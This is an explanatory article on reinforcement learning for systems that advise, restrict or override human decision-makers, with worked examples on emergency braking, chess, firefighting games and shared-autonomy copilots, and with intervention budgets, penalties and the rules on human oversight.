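# Reinforcement learning for machines that advise or correct human decision-makers

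## A person decides and a machine may step in

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. Usually the program chooses the actions, but in a smaller branch of the field a person does, and the program learns when to offer advice, narrow the person's options or act in the person's place. Researchers have tried such systems on chess players and players of a firefighting game, and cite driving and medicine among the eventual uses.

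Automatic emergency braking is a simple example of this arrangement. The driver controls the car, and the braking system does nothing for almost the whole journey. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires such a system to detect a likely forward collision, warn the driver, and brake if the driver does not respond. When another car is in the way and the system can foresee the crash early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking. The regulation does not require the system to learn, but the case has all the parts of the learning problem.

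### States, values and advantages

The car's *state* at any moment includes its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the wetness of the road. The driver takes an *action*, such as braking or holding speed. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward* scores each step, for example with a large negative number for a crash and a small negative number for lost time. Together, these four parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

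A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *human policy*, written π_H, is the policy the driver follows when the machine does not intervene. Most designs treat it as fixed.

Two quantities measure how well things are likely to go. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a study of chess players, define them for episodes of limited length in which later rewards count as much as early ones:

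- V^{π_H}(s), the human value function, is the total reward to expect from state s if the person carries on alone.
- Q^{π_H}(s, a) is the total reward to expect if action a happens now and the person carries on alone afterwards. It equals the immediate reward of a plus the average of V^{π_H} over the states that may follow.

The difference Q^{π_H}(s, a) − V^{π_H}(s) is the *advantage* of action a. It is the average gain if the machine forces a in this state instead of letting the person choose.

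Suppose that a crash costs 100, and that braking now costs 1 in lost time and ends the danger. Holding speed costs nothing at once, but it leaves a gap so short that one time in five the driver will crash. Then Q is −1 for braking and −20 for holding speed. V is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely the driver is to do each. Compare an attentive driver with a distracted one, who differ in this state and behave alike afterwards:

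| Driver | Chance of braking | V | Advantage of braking | Advantage of holding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −17.1 |
| Distracted | 0.4 | −12.4 | +11.4 | −7.6 |

The road and the two Q values are the same in both rows, but a forced stop is worth six times as much to the distracted driver because the value of stepping in depends on what the person would otherwise have done.

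Narayanan and colleagues divide the machine's part into a gate and an override policy. The gate, φ(s), is the probability that the machine intervenes in state s, and the override policy gives the action it then takes. Combining these with the human policy produces an effective policy, in which the machine's action happens with probability φ(s) and the person's happens otherwise. If the machine forces the distracted driver's car to brake half the time, the chance of braking rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the expected outcome improves from −12.4 to −6.7.

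### The reverse arrangement

Readers who know "human in the loop" learning have probably seen the reverse arrangement, in which a machine acts and a person supervises. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) describes one such scheme, Human Intervention RL. A person watched a program learn Atari games, blocked any catastrophic move and substituted a safe one, until a classifier (the "Blocker") trained on about four and a half hours of these decisions could take over. The program then had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight.

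According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems for training physical robots generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving those jobs to a second learning program and keeping the human as a backup.

The advantage calculation above is close to the one *MILE* (2025) uses to model the reverse case, in which a person supervises a robot. The person tends to intervene when their own action looks clearly better than the one they expect from the robot, and the margin they require grows with the effort of taking over.

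Human Intervention RL penalizes blocked moves to change the program's policy. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) instead aim to improve the results of a human policy without changing the policy itself. A person can also ignore advice or tire of it, whereas an Atari program cannot override its Blocker.

### From proposal to execution

Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, divide the process that can lead to an override into three stages. First, one party proposes an action. Second, the other party evaluates it in a context that the model describes with two variables: how authority is divided between person and machine, and how much attention is available for the evaluation. Third, the evaluation leads to an executed action, which may be the proposal or something else. Only the executed action changes the state of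 the world.

An ordinary MDP can represent all this without naming the stages, since its transition probabilities can include the chance that a person refuses a suggestion. Shekhar and colleagues accept this and show that their model reduces to an MDP whose state also records authority and attention. They think their version is easier to maintain, because a designer who revises the model of how people judge advice changes one function instead of many separate transitions. They have not yet measured how much work this saves.

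Their worked example has a person, a robot and three bridges. The safe bridge gives a reward of 15 at once and then 10 more with probability 0.8. The second gives the person a reward of -15 at once and then 150 with probability 0.99. The third gives the robot 20 at once and then 112 with probability 0.9. The person is short-sighted and multiplies the later reward by 0.2, while the robot multiplies it by 0.99. Acting alone, the person takes the safe bridge, which is worth 16.6 to the person, and the robot takes the third, which is worth about 120 to the robot.

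Now suppose the robot can only suggest the second bridge. If the person accepts, the crossing is worth its long-run value in the model, about 132. If not, the person takes the safe bridge, which is worth 16.6. With acceptance probability ρ, the advice is worth 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ), which is about 126 when ρ is 0.95 and about 40 when ρ is 0.2. Advising beats full autonomy only once ρ reaches about 0.90.

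The calculation values acceptance over the long horizon and refusal over the short one. Using the long horizon for both would raise the value of the safe bridge to 22.9 and barely change the threshold. Over the short horizon, which is the one the person uses, the second bridge is worth 14.7, less than the safe one, so refusing would be sensible from that person's point of view.

Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model on a small simulated grid, with a formula standing in for the person's judgement. At a square above the second bridge, the best suggestion at low attention was to move left, away from the bridge. At the two highest attention levels, it was to move down, onto the bridge. Higher attention changed only the odds that the person would accept the suggestion and carry it out well, not the robot's abilities.

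### Forms of influence and who has the last word

The three stages help distinguish forms of influence that otherwise look alike. With **advice**, the machine proposes, and the person evaluates and executes. Chen and colleagues describe each step as a sequence in which the state arises, the machine advises or defers (stays silent), the person acts, and the next state follows from the person's action. With a collision warning, the machine does even less, since it signals a danger and the driver decides how to respond.

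A **request for authorisation** differs from advice at the third stage. Shekhar and colleagues use the same acceptance rule for both, but when the person approves a request, the robot carries out the action, so how well it is done depends on the robot's skill. If the person refuses, control passes to them.

In an **override** the machine's action replaces the person's, and in the chess model of Narayanan and colleagues that replacement is final for that move. In cars, however, the UN regulation lets the driver cancel the braking at any time by a conscious act, such as steering or flooring the accelerator. It also allows an off switch, provided that the switch requires at least two deliberate actions, does not work above 10 km/h, and resets each time the driver starts the car. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is stricter. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency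 Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) forbids any manual control whose sole purpose is to deactivate the automatic braking. Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, although *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that in March 2026 the US government was preparing a proposal to give them two more years.

**Restricting the options** lets the machine rule out some actions and leaves the person to choose among the rest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire by choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. A trained program scored every burning tile, and players could pick only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best, with a number, ε, setting how close. At ε = 1 every tile is available, and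 near ε = 0 only the top-scoring tile remains, so the program in effect overrides the player. At the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than people playing without help and about 2% higher than the program on its own.

People restrict machines in the same way. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, considered a supervisor whose estimate of each action's value is off by at most β. If the supervisor removes only actions that look more than 2β worse than the apparent best, the truly best action always remains, because the supervisor can underrate it by at most β and overrate a rival by at most β. By the same reasoning, no remaining action is more than 4β worse than the best. However, these values assume optimal choices at every later step, which a person choosing from the remaining actions may not make.

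In **blended control**, the person and the machine act at the same time instead of taking turns. In shared autonomy, in the narrow sense of the term, a person (the pilot) and a machine (the copilot) continuously steer one device, which follows some mixture of their commands. Emergency braking can also work this way. NHTSA describes a system that brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Because a rule determines how the two commands are mixed, whoever wrote that rule has the final say, rather than the person or the machine.

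The machine can also take **control for a time**. Straitouri and colleagues call designs in which a person acts in some states and a machine in the rest "algorithmic triage". Whoever holds control makes the final decisions until the next handover, so the rule for switching is the important part of the design. Shekhar and colleagues include a less orderly version, recovery, in which a fallback policy takes over because the interaction has broken down, for instance when the person has stopped paying attention.

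Few systems choose among these forms as they go. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the wider field, found that researchers mostly study the choice, shaping and timing of interventions separately, and that only the work based on reinforcement learning has the system choose from the whole range of interventions.

### Why a sequence is harder than a single prediction

Much of the research on machines that support human judgement concerns one-off predictions. For example, a doctor labels a scan and a program offers a second opinion. The label chosen doesn't affect the next scan, so researchers can judge whether the program should have offered its opinion by comparing both answers with the correct one.

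In a sequence of decisions, an intervention affects what the person faces next. Suppose the car can brake hard or gently. Hard braking has an immediate reward of −1 but leaves a lorry close behind, and this driver can expect to lose another 6 in that situation. Gentle braking has an immediate reward of −3, because it risks touching the car in front, but the driver can expect to lose only 1 more afterwards. Hard braking is better if only the immediate reward counts, but gentle braking is better once the next state is included, with a total of −4 against −7. The ranking changes entirely because of the V^{π_H} term in Q, and to estimate that term a designer has to predict how this driver copes with lorries.

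The prediction gets harder when the machine may step in more than once. Q^{π_H} is the value if the person carries on alone, an assumption that each further intervention makes less true. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the right value is then the one under the effective policy, which depends on the gate and override policy that the designer is trying to choose.

The machine's interventions also shift the data. Records of unaided drivers contain few of the situations that follow a forced stop, so a model fitted to those records will be weakest where the machine has just acted. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem with the supervisor. Their Blocker had learned from a beginner's moves, and as the game-playing program improved, the mix of situations and moves reaching the Blocker came to differ from the mix in its training data.

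## Treating the human policy as fixed

In the examples so far, the driver's chance of braking in a given state never changes. Calling a human policy "fixed" can mean that π_H is constant in the model, so the same state always gives the same action probabilities when the machine is silent. It can also mean that the designer does not try to train the person, or that the real person does not change. Most designers, including Chen and colleagues, fix the policy in the first two senses and hope that the real person stays roughly as the model describes.

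A fixed policy can still describe someone whose behaviour varies. The chess model of Narayanan and colleagues takes the player's rating as an input, so it gives different policies for players rated 1200 and 1500. If the player improves, the designer can enter the new rating. Chen and colleagues let π_H depend on the step of the episode, which could capture a person who tires at a predictable rate. Treating the policy as fixed excludes only changes that the model's inputs do not record, such as when a driver gradually stops checking the mirrors because the car has always given a warning.

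### Turning the person into part of the environment

Let m be the machine's move, which may be silence, advice or an override. In state s, the person then takes action a with probability P(a|s, m). If the machine stays silent, this is the human policy π_H(a|s), and if it overrides, its chosen action happens with certainty. Advice can influence the action but doesn't guarantee it, since the person may refuse.

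The next state depends on the action and not on who suggested it. To find the chance of reaching state s' after move m, multiply the chance of each action by the chance that it leads to s', and add up the results. The reward works the same way:

p_M(s'|s, m) = Σ_a p(s'|s, a) P(a|s, m)

r_M(s, m) = Σ_a r(s, a) P(a|s, m)

The person's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The problem is now an ordinary MDP in which the machine is the decision-maker and the person is part of the environment.

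Suppose the gap to the car ahead is either wide or short. Braking always costs 1. Holding speed costs nothing when the gap is wide and 5 on average, in damage, when it is short. From a wide gap, the next gap is short with probability 0.1 after braking and 0.3 after holding speed. From a short gap, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The driver is the distracted one from before, who brakes at a short gap with probability 0.4, and at a wide gap with probability 0.2. After a warning, the driver brakes with probability 0.8 in either state. Averaging over the driver's response gives the machine's MDP:

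| Gap now | Machine's move | Chance of braking | Chance that the next gap is short | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Silence | 0.2 | 0.26 | −0.2 |
| Wide | Warning | 0.8 | 0.14 | −0.8 |
| Short | Silence | 0.4 | 0.62 | −3.4 |
| Short | Warning | 0.8 | 0.34 | −1.8 |

For example, the 0.62 in the third row is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9. We solve the MDP by working backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, the machine should warn at a short gap and stay silent at a wide one, because those actions have higher immediate rewards. With two decisions left, a warning at a short gap is worth −1.8 now plus the average reward from the final decision, for a total of −2.54, compared with −4.59 for silence. At a wide gap, silence is worth −0.82 and a warning −1.22, so the rule stays the same.

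In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) use the same construction for a doctor or manager who follows only some recommendations. They point out that standard methods for solving MDPs can then compute the best advice efficiently, and that the best advice can be a rule with one recommendation per state.

The averaging requires the person's response to depend only on the current state and move. Suppose the 0.4 in the table describes a population in which 40% of drivers always brake at a short gap and 60% never do. The chance that a driver fails to brake at two short gaps in a row is then 0.6, but the table implies 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The driver's response to the first gap also reveals which kind of driver they are, which the table cannot record. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that averaging is exact when a person decides afresh at each step whether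 to comply. They leave open whether it is exact when random decisions persist from step to step.

In shared autonomy the machine observes the person's command before it acts, so the human policy enters at a different point, in the transition to the next state. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) defines the machine's state as the world state s paired with the person's current command a_H. After the machine executes action a, the probability of the next pair is p(s'|s, a) multiplied by π_H(a_H'|s'), where a_H' is the person's next command. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) likewise treats the user as "part of the external environment" for the copilot, and the user's commands as another sensor reading.

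### Why designers make the assumption

One reason to treat π_H as fixed is that the designer may only want better results from the person as they are, as Chen and colleagues do. Tan and colleagues mention assistive robots and video games for people with disabilities, whose users may want to do as much as possible themselves. They also mention software that helps train employees, where the assistance should shrink as the trainee learns. A constant π_H suits the first two uses but not the third, which is meant to improve π_H.

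A second, mathematical reason is that the machine's transition probabilities contain P(a|s, m), so if the person's responses drift, last month's data come from a different MDP than today's. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered letting compliance depend on earlier advice. They conjecture that this would be intractable for decisions with many stages, and add that any assumed rule for how trust rises or falls could be wrong. Methods for drifting MDPs exist, but they need some limit on the drift, for instance that it is slow or comes in occasional jumps.

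A known, constant policy also reduces the data needed. Chen and colleagues studied a case in which the designer knows the environment and π_H and must learn only how often the person follows advice. Their bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the episode's length, compared with the cube for a comparable general-purpose method.

Training people is also slow, and each new user needs it again. Using people as practice partners for the machine takes a lot of their time too. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) trained a copilot for the game Lunar Lander over 100 million time steps. At the 50 frames per second that Reddy and colleagues give for the game, a human pilot would have to play for 23 days without a break. A frozen model that imitates a person can play instead and, as Reddy and colleagues note of simulated pilots, does not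 run out of patience.

A further reason is that, when the machine can defer, its best policy in the model can never do worse than leaving the person alone. The last part of this section sets out the conditions for this guarantee.

Finally, a machine that steps in only at particular moments and leaves the person's way of deciding alone respects their autonomy and makes it easier to hold them responsible for the outcome. The law offers some support for keeping people in charge, but less for assuming that their way of deciding stays the same. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight rule in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The rule requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must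 be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

The rule does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. EU lawmakers postponed these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

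Advice fits Article 14 well because an overseer can ignore it, while an override that nobody can cancel or reverse fits badly. But nothing in the article requires a designer to treat π_H as constant. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. This requirement makes sense only if recommendations can change how people decide. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for mitigating it unequally between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems.

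### Where the human policy comes from

Designers can rarely observe π_H directly. One way to obtain it is **behavioural cloning**, which trains a model on records of people's decisions to predict what they do in each state. Narayanan and colleagues adapted an existing chess network using 256 million positions from online games, with players' ratings spread evenly from 400 to 2800. One output of the network predicts the player's move, which gives π_H. Another predicts the result of the game if people of that strength play on, so the designer can get V^{π_H} without simulating the rest of the game.

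Few fields have records on that scale. Schaff and Walter trained clones to imitate nine novices at Lunar Lander and 14 flying a simulated drone. On their own, the Lunar Lander clones landed successfully in 0.3% of attempts and crashed in 99.6%. A copilot trained with them still significantly raised the success rate of each of 16 human participants, who averaged about 90% with its help. Schaff and Walter think the clones were useful because they made human-like mistakes. A model that poorly predicts how well people perform can evidently still expose the copilot to the right kinds of error.

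A second way is to **infer parameters**. The designer assumes that the person is pursuing some goal under some limitation, and estimates the parameters that best explain the person's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Narayanan and colleagues name as an alternative to cloning, estimates the reward function that the person seems to be maximising. Other work describes the person by parameters such as how heavily they discount the future, as in the bridge example. Estimating a few parameters takes less data than training a clone, and the resulting model can predict behaviour in states that the records do not contain. These predictions are reliable only if the designer's assumptions about the person are roughly right.

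The third way is to **leave the policy unknown and sample it**. Instead of using a formula for π_H, a learning program tries an action, observes the next state and reward, and learns the action's value with the person's response already included. Reddy and colleagues first trained a copilot without a pilot, then continued its training with data from each of 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Tan and colleagues also did not assume a known policy, and drew their samples from simulated users.

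A designer who uses samples still has to choose a human model, because whoever supplies the samples becomes the model. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated pilots. A "sensor" pilot steered towards the landing site but ignored gravity, while a "laggy" pilot was competent but kept repeating its last action. The sensor pilot landed successfully 46% of the time with a copilot trained on the sensor pilot, but never with one trained on the laggy pilot. The laggy pilot's success rate varied much less, staying between 29% and 38% whichever pilot the copilot had trained with. Schaff and Walter concluded from their own tests that the training pilot has to be similar enough to the eventual user. They list the need for a human model as a limitation of their method, because people adapt to the assistant, which makes a good model hard to build.

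### Never worse than silence, and when that fails

The performance floor holds because the machine can always stay silent, and under silence the person follows π_H. A machine that is always silent therefore has a value of exactly V^{π_H}. The best policy in the machine's MDP is at least as good as any other, including permanent silence. In the driving example, with two decisions left and a short gap, the best policy has a value of −2.54 and permanent silence has a value of −5.58.

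Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove a related result for a machine that must always recommend something. Such a machine can fall back on recommending what the person would have done anyway, but the designer has to know π_H for this to work, whereas a machine that can stay silent reproduces π_H without that knowledge.

Both results concern averages, so a particular driver on a particular day may still do worse with help. Both also assume that the model is correct, and the lower bound can fail in several ways.

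Suppose the designer of the warning system modelled the distracted driver, but the attentive one buys the car. Left alone, this driver brakes at a short gap with probability 0.9. A warning draws the driver's eyes to the dashboard and lowers the probability to 0.8, which is also the model's probability of braking after a warning. With two decisions left at a short gap, the model predicts that warnings will improve the expected outcome from −5.58 to −2.54, but they actually worsen it from −1.92 to −2.54. The guarantee fails even though the model is wrong only about what the driver does without a warning. The same can happen if the designer modelled the driver correctly at first but the driver later became more careful.

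The model can also be wrong about how people respond to advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example that they connect to a newly introduced treatment. A doctor's usual choice gives a reward of 1 in every period after the first. The new treatment adds an immediate reward of 0.1 and gives the same later rewards if the doctor follows it up correctly. If the doctor falls back on old habits at the second step, the reward is −1 in every later period. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the usual choice is worth 0.5 and the new treatment, with correct follow-up, is worth 0.55.

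A machine that assumes full compliance recommends the new treatment. If the doctor follows each recommendation with probability 0.9, the expected value is 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 the doctor would achieve alone. If the probability is 0.5, the expected value falls to 0.275. The advice helps only when the probability exceeds 0.95, because a doctor who accepts the first recommendation and ignores the second ends up in a state that the old habits do not suit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that for any level of compliance short of complete, there are problems in which this loss is arbitrarily large. A machine that used the correct compliance probability would recommend the usual treatment here, and the expected value would remain 0.5.

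Small errors in the human model can also add up. If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most δ, the machine's chosen policy can be up to 2δ worse than silence, because the estimate may be δ too high for the chosen policy and δ too low for silence. Over a long episode, δ can be large. Suppose the modelled and real person would choose differently at most one time in a hundred in each state, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The chance that their histories have diverged by step t is then at most t per cent. Over 40 steps, this allows an error in estimated value of up to 8.2, out of a maximum total reward of 40. Typical errors will be smaller, but the bound shows why a clone that predicts single actions well may still give poor estimates of value.

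Reddy and colleagues report a case that looks like such a failure. A "noisy" pilot, which sometimes pressed random keys, landed successfully 15% of the time alone and 4% of the time with a copilot trained without any pilot. These figures come from separate runs of only 100 episodes each, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Even with a perfect human model, the floor applies only to the reward that the designer wrote down. Schaff and Walter trained their drone copilots to avoid crashes and fly slowly and level, but gave them no reward for reaching the pilot's target. Compared with no assistance, one copilot reduced crashes from 23.4% to 0.8% of flights for the laggy pilot it had trained with, and raised the average reward from −24 to −0.3. But the share of flights that reached the target fell from 67.6% to 6%, which made the copilot much worse than no assistance for a pilot who wanted to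 get there.

When the human policy is uncertain, the machine can plan for a set of possible policies. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet choose the advice whose worst result over the set is best, and show that this remains efficient to compute if the action probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states. Some people can still do worse with such a plan than with no machine. Suppose the set contains the distracted and the attentive driver. At a short gap with two decisions left, warnings give −2.54 for both drivers. Silence gives −5.58 for the distracted driver and −1.92 for the attentive one. The worst result is better with warnings, so the machine warns, and the attentive driver does worse than with no machine. To protect both drivers, the designer would have to maximise the smallest improvement over silence. For this pair, a machine that cannot tell the drivers apart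 would then say nothing.

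## Choosing when to intervene

A machine that can override the person at any step, and that maximises only reward, will intervene almost constantly. V^{π_H}(s) averages Q^{π_H}(s, a) over the person's likely actions, so the best action is always worth at least as much as that average. Forcing the best action brings some gain, however small, in every state where the person might do something worse. To make the machine intervene less often, a designer has to limit the number of interventions or penalise each one.

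Chen and colleagues give three reasons to limit advice: advice at every step can annoy people who are driving, gaming or playing sport, an expert hardly needs it, and someone who rarely follows advice gains little from hearing more. Tan and colleagues use the number of interventions as a proxy for the user's experience, because each one means that the device did not carry out the person's command.

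### Critical states

One way to measure how much a state matters is to take the advantage of the best action:

C(s) = max_a Q^{π_H}(s, a) − V^{π_H}(s)

A state is critical if C(s) exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. In the braking example, C was 11.4 for the distracted driver and 1.9 for the attentive one, so with a threshold of 5, the same short gap is critical only for the distracted driver. If the machine can only advise, the value of giving the advice replaces Q, and the gain shrinks as the person becomes more likely to ignore the advice.

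The idea of saving advice for important states comes from research on programs that teach other programs. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor limited how many times a teacher program could suggest actions to a student program. In tests on Mountain Car and Pac-Man, the effect of the same amount of advice on the student's learning depended on when the student received it.

*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two simple rules for using a limited advice budget. Early advising gives advice in the first states the student encounters until the budget runs out. Importance advising gives advice only in states where the gap in Q-value between the best and worst actions, I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a), exceeds a threshold.

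At the short gap, braking had a value of −1 and holding speed a value of −20, so I(s) is 19 for both drivers. I(s) measures how much worse the worst action is than the best, but doesn't include how likely the driver is to take it. Using it to decide when to advise makes some sense for a beginner who acts almost at random, but would waste advice on an attentive driver who already brakes nine times out of ten.

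The teaching problem also differs from the one here because the student is still learning. Advice can improve the student's later choices, and early advice has more time to help. A person with a fixed policy learns nothing from advice, so this reason to favour early moments doesn't apply. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also assumes that the student always follows the advice, but people don't always do so.

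A fixed threshold for intervening works poorly when the number of interventions is limited. Suppose a car may override its driver only once per trip. At each step there is a 10% chance of a serious lapse, in which an override gains 11.4, and otherwise there is a minor lapse, in which it gains 2. At the last step, the machine should use the override in either case. With one step still to come, it should let a minor lapse pass, because saving the override is worth 0.1 × 11.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.94 on average. With ten steps to come, saving it is worth about 8.1. The right threshold therefore falls as fewer steps remain, and it would also be lower if the machine had more overrides left.

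### Budgets and penalties

Tan and colleagues tested a cap and two kinds of penalty in shared autonomy. In their setting, the copilot intervenes when it executes an action different from the pilot's command.

With a *hard budget*, the copilot's state also includes the number of interventions left, b. Once b reaches zero, the pilot's commands always go through, and the copilot loses reward if it tries to change them. Because b is part of the state, the copilot can learn to be more selective when few interventions remain. The cap holds in every episode, but the designer has to choose it in advance.

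With a *fixed penalty*, every intervention subtracts λ from the reward, so the copilot intervenes only when the expected gain exceeds λ. Tan and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid where reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward and stepping into water subtracts 10. They trained copilots with penalties ranging from 3 down to 0. At a high penalty, the copilot intervened only where the simulated person was about to walk into the water. As the penalty fell, it also corrected moves that were merely inefficient. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a designer who doesn't understand the reward function well will have trouble choosing one.

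The *tuned penalty* avoids that choice. The designer states how many interventions are acceptable, and the program looks for the λ that produces that number. Formally, the copilot maximises expected reward on the condition that the expected number of interventions is at most c. The Lagrangian method turns this condition into a price. It seeks the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the expected value of

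Σ r + λ(c − Σ I)

where I is 1 at a step with an intervention and 0 otherwise. If interventions exceed c, the bracket is negative, and a larger λ makes the whole expression smaller. Minimising over λ therefore raises the price until the copilot cuts back.

Waiting for the end of each episode to count interventions would be slow, so Tan and colleagues reinterpret c as a rate per step and adjust λ after every step:

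λ ← λ − η(c − I)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, an intervention changes λ by −0.01 × (0.1 − 1), which raises it by 0.009. A silent step lowers it by 0.001. One intervention and nine silent steps cancel out, so λ settles when the copilot intervenes 10% of the time. If it intervenes 20% of the time, λ rises by an average of 0.001 per step, or by 1 over a thousand steps.

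The 10% is an average over training, so the rate can differ for a particular episode or user. Mathematically, λ must also stay at or above zero, but the algorithm Tan and colleagues print doesn't enforce this. A negative λ would turn the penalty into a bonus, which may be why they describe this method as encouraging the copilot to intervene when the rate is below its target.

They compared all of this with the earlier method of Reddy and colleagues, which overrules a command only if its estimated value falls too far below that of the best action. In Lunar Lander they used four simulated pilots: the laggy, noisy and sensor pilots, and one that did nothing. In the first level of Super Mario Bros. they used only a noisy pilot. For each setting they trained ten copilots and ran each for 100 episodes.

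The fixed penalty achieved the highest rewards with the fewest interventions. In Mario, it came close to the best possible return while intervening on about one step in five (a rate of 0.21).

The hard budget did very badly with the laggy pilot, which took far more steps than the others to finish a flight. A budget of 100 covers half of a 200-step flight but only a tenth of a 1,000-step one, so a budget that suits a quick user can leave a slow one without help for most of the task. With the other three pilots, the hard budget did about as well as the method of Reddy and colleagues and worse than both penalties.

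With the tuned penalty, the copilot earned high rewards but intervened often, whatever the target. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot serve users who want very few interventions. They explain that the copilot still intervenes whenever the benefit exceeds the current penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because with a target of zero the update can only raise λ, and with enough training the penalty should exceed any benefit. If the copilot still intervenes often, it has probably not yet adapted to the current penalty, or the penalty has risen too slowly.

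With the sensor pilot and a fixed penalty of 2, the copilot intervened more often when the lander was falling fast or tilting steeply, and less often at the start of the flight and close to the ground. These are sensible places to help, but the sensor pilot makes the same obvious mistake every time. Tests with simulated pilots also can't show whether people would mind the interventions. A player might find it maddening to have one command in five changed, even with a near-perfect score.

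Later work on hard budgets has not settled whether they beat penalties. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) include the remaining budget in the state and remove any action that would exceed it. They test this on simulated control problems without a human decision-maker. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, their program kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9% of the time. A program with a Lagrangian penalty did so 11.1% of the time because it gave too little insulin. The same learning algorithm without the penalty reached 12.6%, so Mguni and colleagues do not attribute the low figure to the penalty.

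They also found that it helps to separate the decision to act from the decision of how strongly to act. On a simulated running robot with a budget of 200, their program scored 196.5 on average. A program with the same information but a single policy for both decisions scored 29.4, because it always used both of its controls and so used up the budget twice as fast. Their program also scored higher at budgets of 50 and 100, but none of the three differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

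### Fixing the result instead of the number of interventions

Schaff and Walter reverse the problem by having the designer set a target, d, for the expected reward, which the copilot learns to meet with the smallest possible corrections to the pilot's commands. Minimising the corrections discourages the copilot from cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still, which would be enough if the only requirement were to avoid collisions. Their multiplier rises while the reward is below d, which shifts training towards earning reward, and falls once the target is met.

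For a fixed multiplier λ, the two approaches make the same trade-off, because a policy that maximises reward minus λ times interference also minimises interference minus 1/λ times reward. They differ in whether the designer has to choose a target reward or a cap on interventions. Tan and colleagues object that choosing a target reward takes a deep understanding of the environment and the user. Choosing a cap requires only an idea of what the user will tolerate, but it doesn't guarantee any level of task performance.

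The two papers also measure interference differently. Tan and colleagues count any changed command as one intervention, whereas Schaff and Walter measure the size of the change, so their copilot can constantly make small adjustments to the controls and incur little penalty.

People may still notice corrections if there are many small ones, or if the reward favours large ones. Schaff and Walter had 16 people fly the simulated drone. The copilot significantly improved the success rate of seven of them and the crash rate of eleven, and on average they rated it more helpful than a placebo that did nothing. However, a common observation was that it often overrode commands in order to stabilise the drone, so more flights ran out of time. As in the tests with simulated pilots, the copilot's reward did not depend on whether the drone reached the target.

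### A cost for each piece of advice

Chen and colleagues apply the fixed penalty to advice. In their model, the machine incurs a penalty β each time it advises and none when it defers. The penalty can represent the annoyance that advice causes people, or designers can use it simply to make the machine advise less often.

Their Proposition 1 states what a piece of advice is then worth. Let Q*(s, m) be the expected reward, leaving out all β charges, if the machine gives advice m now and the best possible advice from then on. Whenever the best policy under the cost β gives advice m in state s,

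Q*(s, m) − V^{π_H}(s) ≥ β

The proof starts with the policy of never advising. That policy incurs no penalty and has value V^{π_H}(s), so the best policy must have at least that value after penalties. If the best policy advises now, it incurs the penalty β at least once, so its value after penalties is at most Q*(s, m) − β. Therefore Q*(s, m) − β is at least V^{π_H}(s).

In the warning system from the previous section, with one decision left at a short gap, a warning improves the expected reward from −3.4 to −1.8, so the machine warns if β is below 1.6. With two decisions left, one immediate warning improves it from −5.58 to −3.09, so the machine warns if β is below about 2.5. At a wide gap, a warning lowers the expected reward, so the machine does not warn, however small β is.

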